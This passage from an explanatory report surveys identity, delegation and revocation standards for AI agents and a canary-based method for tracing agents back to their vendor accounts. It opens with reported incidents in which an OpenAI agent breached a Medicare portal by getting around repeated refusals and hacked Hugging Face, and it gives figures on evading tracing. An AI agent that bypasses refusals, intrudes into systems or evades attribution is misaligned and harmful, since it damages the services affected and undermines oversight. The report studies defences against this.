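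Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used those documents to reconstruct the response. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on September 10 at an address for public tip-offs, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. By Stone's count, OpenAI took 54 days to discover what its agent had done and about 30 more to tell the government.

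Identification seems to have caused very little of this delay. In the published timeline, Services Australia started investigating only after it read the email in which OpenAI said the model was its own. OpenAI didn't notice the incident for the first 54 days and then knew about it for another 30 without reporting it, and a token can't make a company monitor its tests or report what it finds.

An agent ID might have helped if the portal had required one and logged it, because the agency could then have found OpenAI's name in its records. But somebody would have had to look, and nothing in the timeline suggests that anyone suspected a problem. Tokens also depend on the service to enforce its rules, and the prime minister said this agent had found a way around repeated refusals. Outsiders can sometimes identify an operator without an ID. Martin reported that Transluce, a non-profit research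 lab, had used public records to link similar activity on other websites to OpenAI.

Identification may have mattered more in July, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported an intruder to law enforcement. According to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, OpenAI disclosed five days later that the intruder was its own agent. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI hadn't noticed until well after the attacker was contained and the FBI alerted. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, so it could have used a reliable ID to find out whom to call. But an agent breaking into a system doesn't need to show its credentials, so OpenAI would have had to attach the ID to all its agents' traffic at a point the agents couldn't control.

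By late September, everyone knew whose agent was involved in the Medicare case, and the argument turned to what OpenAI owed. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) asked who pays when an agent goes rogue. Stone was more concerned with OpenAI's duty to tell the government once the company knew. Information Age reported that the incident has strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

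## Chains of agents, revocation and adoption, October 2025 to December 2026

The January 2025 design is easiest to apply when one agent deals with one service for one user. The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, considers more complex cases. Its main finding is that existing standards work well for an agent inside one company while its user is present, but fall short when the agent deals with other organizations, works unattended for a long time or passes tasks to other agents.

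Inside a company, an assistant may search the customer database and update a project tracker. Both tools trust the company's login system, so an administrator can set the agent's permissions, or cut it off, in one place. South and his co-authors contrast this with a financial agent that collects data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency, where no single login service has authority over all three. In another of their examples, an agent spends weeks setting up a new employee's equipment and benefits. A token tied to a manager's login session would expire long before the agent finished, so the agent needs its own long-lasting credentials, which are more valuable to a thief.

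Shared agents can expose private data even within a company. A chief financial officer's agent that answers questions in a team chat may reveal salaries, because OAuth 2.0 gives it one person's permissions and there is no standard way to limit it to what everyone in the chat is allowed to see.

### Passing authority down a chain

In recursive delegation, an agent passes part of its task and authority to another agent. Suppose Maya gives her travel agent $1,500 for a conference trip. It asks a hotel agent to book a room, with a limit of $400 per booking. The hotel agent asks a third agent to compare prices, which requires no permission to spend. The scope of the authority should shrink at each step, and a hotel should be able to check that the authority began with Maya and that no agent widened it.

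One way to do this is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard published in 2020. The travel agent sends its token to an authorization server and requests a narrower one for the hotel agent. The server can refuse, record the handover, and stop issuing tokens once Maya revokes her permission. But each handover requires a request to the server, and the hotel has to trust that server.

Other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder narrow a token offline. In a Macaroon, the issuer computes a signature s₀ from a secret key and the token's identifier. To add the restriction "hotels only", the travel agent computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "hotels only") and passes on s₁ but not s₀. The hotel agent can add further restrictions in the same way but can't remove one, because HMAC is a one-way function. A service that holds the secret key repeats the calculation and accepts the token only if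 the result matches. Biscuits use public-key signatures instead, so a service can check them without holding a secret.

This is fast and works without a central server, but anyone who obtains such a token, even by theft, may be able to use it. The restrictions also don't by themselves show which agents passed the token along, which an investigator would want to know.

Both approaches need services to agree on what permissions mean. In *AI Identity*, an April review of about 80 sources, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions across a chain. A hotel's software might be unable to determine whether "manage reservations" is narrower than "book travel". They found no production-ready standard that let every service in a chain trace authority back to the person who first granted it.

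### Revoking a token that nobody checks online

Suppose the hotel agent holds an offline token that lasts 60 minutes. At minute 10, Maya notices the agent is booking rooms in the wrong city and revokes her travel agent's access. Her login service records the change immediately, but a hotel that checks tokens offline doesn't contact it. The signature is still valid, so the token may work for another 50 minutes, and so may any narrower copies the hotel agent has given to others. Token exchange reduces this problem because the server can refuse to issue new tokens from minute 10. Tokens it has already issued may still work until they expire, unless each service checks with the server.

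Shortening the token's lifetime helps, but a fast agent can do a lot in five minutes, so South and his co-authors suggest limiting the number of uses. If the token allows three bookings of up to $400 each, Maya can lose at most $1,200, however late the revocation arrives.

However, somebody has to count the uses. A single hotel chain can do this in its own database, but three unconnected chains that check the token offline might each accept three bookings. The total would be nine bookings and $3,600, more than twice Maya's whole budget. The chains could share a counter, but that would require the kind of online check that the offline token was meant to avoid.

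The white paper also describes faster ways to send notice of a revocation. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets services exchange security alerts almost immediately, and a newer protocol lets a login service send a website a command to end a user's session. Both work only with services that support them. If somebody has taken over an agent, its owner should also delete its registration everywhere, because an agent that loses its token but keeps its account may be able to get a new token.

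### Approving thousands of actions

In one of the white paper's examples, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will get the most clicks. Within seconds, the agent may make hundreds of requests to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. The analyst can't review them all, and asking her about each one would cause prompt fatigue.

South and his co-authors propose that she, or an administrator, approve a policy instead. The policy might set a total budget and a list of campaigns, which the advertising service would enforce. They also propose risk-based approval, where routine requests go through automatically and unusual ones go to a person. Using CIBA, an existing OpenID standard, such a request can go to the person's phone while the agent continues with other work.

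Both proposals replace one difficulty with another. A policy protects people only if they make it narrow enough, and in Yan's experiment most people put off the decision by choosing "ask". Risk-based approval works only if the system can identify unusual requests. Maya's $700 ticket to Dallas came from an airline she already used and cost less than her limit, so it might have looked routine. Otsuka and colleagues object that approval through CIBA can't keep pace with autonomous agents. They are right if agents ask about everything, but the white paper reserves CIBA mainly for exceptions, so the workload depends on how many requests the system flags.

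Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the white paper also covers, records consent in two signed documents. An intent mandate contains the user's instruction, and a cart mandate records approval of a particular purchase. If Maya had to sign the cart mandate herself, she might notice that the ticket was to Dallas. But for tasks she has authorized in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate on her behalf when the purchase meets her conditions, without her reviewing it first.

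NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, compares excessive requests to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until the victim approves one. It also warns about an MCP feature that allows requests to the user for more information during a task. If the user answers such a request with a password, the agent can impersonate them.

### Agents that operate a browser

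These controls largely don't apply to an agent that uses a website through a browser. The agent uses the person's own login, so the site has no $400 limit or list of permitted actions to check. Many sites respond by blocking automated visitors, including agents that people have good reasons to use.

Web Bot Auth is a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth 2.0, meant to help websites admit some automated traffic. The company that runs an agent signs its web requests with a private key and publishes the matching public key in an online directory, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the goal as letting a server verify who is sending automated requests. Unlike a name or an internet address, the signature can't be faked without the private key.

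A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the platform that runs the agent, which may act for millions of people. It doesn't prove who the user is, what she approved, or that the agent will behave well. South and his co-authors call this a "passport for agents", which is too generous, because a passport identifies one person and a government vouches for it. A companion IETF draft from May 2026 lets operators publish a card with an agent's purpose and expected request rate, but they write it themselves.

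An agent can also omit the signature, so the method helps a site recognize platforms that want to be recognized but does little to expose the others. South and his co-authors foresee a two-tiered web where identified agents get permissioned access and anonymous ones face restrictions.

### Tracing an agent through its vendor

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, submitted May 2026) proposes a way to trace agents that carry no ID. Most capable agents send what they read to a language model hosted by a vendor, which can log each request under a customer's account. A victim who sees what an agent does can't see which account is behind it, and the vendor doesn't know that its customer's agent is causing harm somewhere else.

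Their method connects the two with a canary, a recognizable signal in something the agent reads. If an unknown agent is flooding a hotel with messages, an authorized investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, can put an unusual reference code in the hotel's reply. When the agent passes the reply to its model, the code enters the vendor's logs. The investigator then sends the code and a narrow time window to the vendors, and each searches its own records. A vendor that finds the code can warn or suspend the customer, or identify the customer to investigators through the proper legal process. Nobody has to register an agent in advance, and investigators don't see unrelated customers' sessions.

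A code is enough when the agent's owner isn't trying to hide. In the tests, the search found every code that reached the model, although ordinary processing of web pages sometimes removed a code first. For owners who do try to hide, the researchers used combinations of features such as the topic and tone of a message. Each feature is common, but several together within a short period are less so. They tested combinations of five features, with these results:

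| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found despite targeted evasion | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The evasion results apply to an owner who knows every feature investigators might use, but not which five they chose. Such an owner can defeat the method in most conversations, but evasion can make the agent worse at its task. In separate hacking tests with six features, it cut the share of challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17%.

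False matches are a bigger obstacle. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search window, about 150 would be wrongly matched at a rate of 1.5%. A stricter version with nine features reduced the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 conversations, but found only 79.0% of the marked ones. The method therefore produces a list of possible matches, and Chocron and colleagues want an abuse or legal team to review them before anyone acts on them.

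The method also can't trace agents whose owners run the model on their own machines, a gap it shares with Chan's IDs. It works only if vendors keep logs and cooperate, and if the agent reads the planted content, which an agent that makes one fraudulent purchase and leaves may never do. The researchers tested it on synthetic conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking challenges, not on a vendor's live traffic.

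Northfield Air can use a delegation token to refuse a $950 purchase before it happens, while tracing may later find the account behind an agent that never presented a token. Tracing undermines the claim that accountability requires every agent to carry an ID, but a service cannot use it to check what an agent's user has permitted.

### Standards and actual use by December 2026

In their April review, Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, drafts and guidelines, and rated only one entry, SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work, as ready for production. SPIFFE and WIMSE give each running program a cryptographic identity but don't determine what the program may do. They rated OAuth 2.0 and MCP as partial solutions, and listed five gaps: verifying what an agent intends, accountability along chains of agents, the integrity of an agent's identity, governance and enforcement, and the sustainability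 of running such systems.

The review concludes that agent identity needs new foundations, because a valid credential can't show what an agent will do next. South and his co-authors, like NIST, prefer to build on existing standards. The evidence favours existing standards for agents inside one company, and the review itself reports that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production. For long chains across several companies, the review makes a strong case that something is missing. But showing an agent's intent may be too much to ask of any identity system, just as a valid passport can't show whether its holder will commit a crime.

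The Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) authorization rules, which are published and in force, have improved gradually. The November 2025 revision lets an agent request further permissions as it needs them, so users don't have to grant everything at the start. The revision of July 28, 2026 made six more changes to authorization. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that an agent's software must now tie each credential to the authorization server that issued it, and must check which server sent an authorization response if the response includes that information. This makes it harder to confuse one service's credentials with another's. Tabata notes that none of the changes is a fundamentally new idea, and none of them traces authority through a chain of agents.

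NIST's work specifically on agents was still preparatory. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to apply identity standards to agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments and had no project description. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) NIST finalized guidance on protecting access tokens in September, but it covers tokens in general.

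The planned project concerns enterprise settings, where agents are easier to manage. NIST acknowledges in its August post that consumer agents are harder, because a business has little control over a customer's agent.

Adoption was further behind. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys, which don't identify the agent making a request. Microsoft, Okta and others sell identity systems for agents, but the October 2025 white paper found that these worked together only to a limited extent. In August 2026, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

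Web Bot Auth was in use while its standard was still being drafted. Slides from an IETF meeting list public implementations in five programming languages, and Cloudflare and Vercel are among the companies behind it, according to the white paper. An IETF working group took over the main draft only on September 1, 2026, and the draft remained a work in progress.

On December 1, Flanagan (2026) reported in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that two other IETF groups had discussed the more basic question of whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Chan and colleagues had built their 2024 proposal on that distinction. Flanagan also questioned how often a service needs to know who is behind an agent, since it can sometimes verify that the agent has permission to act without learning who granted that permission.
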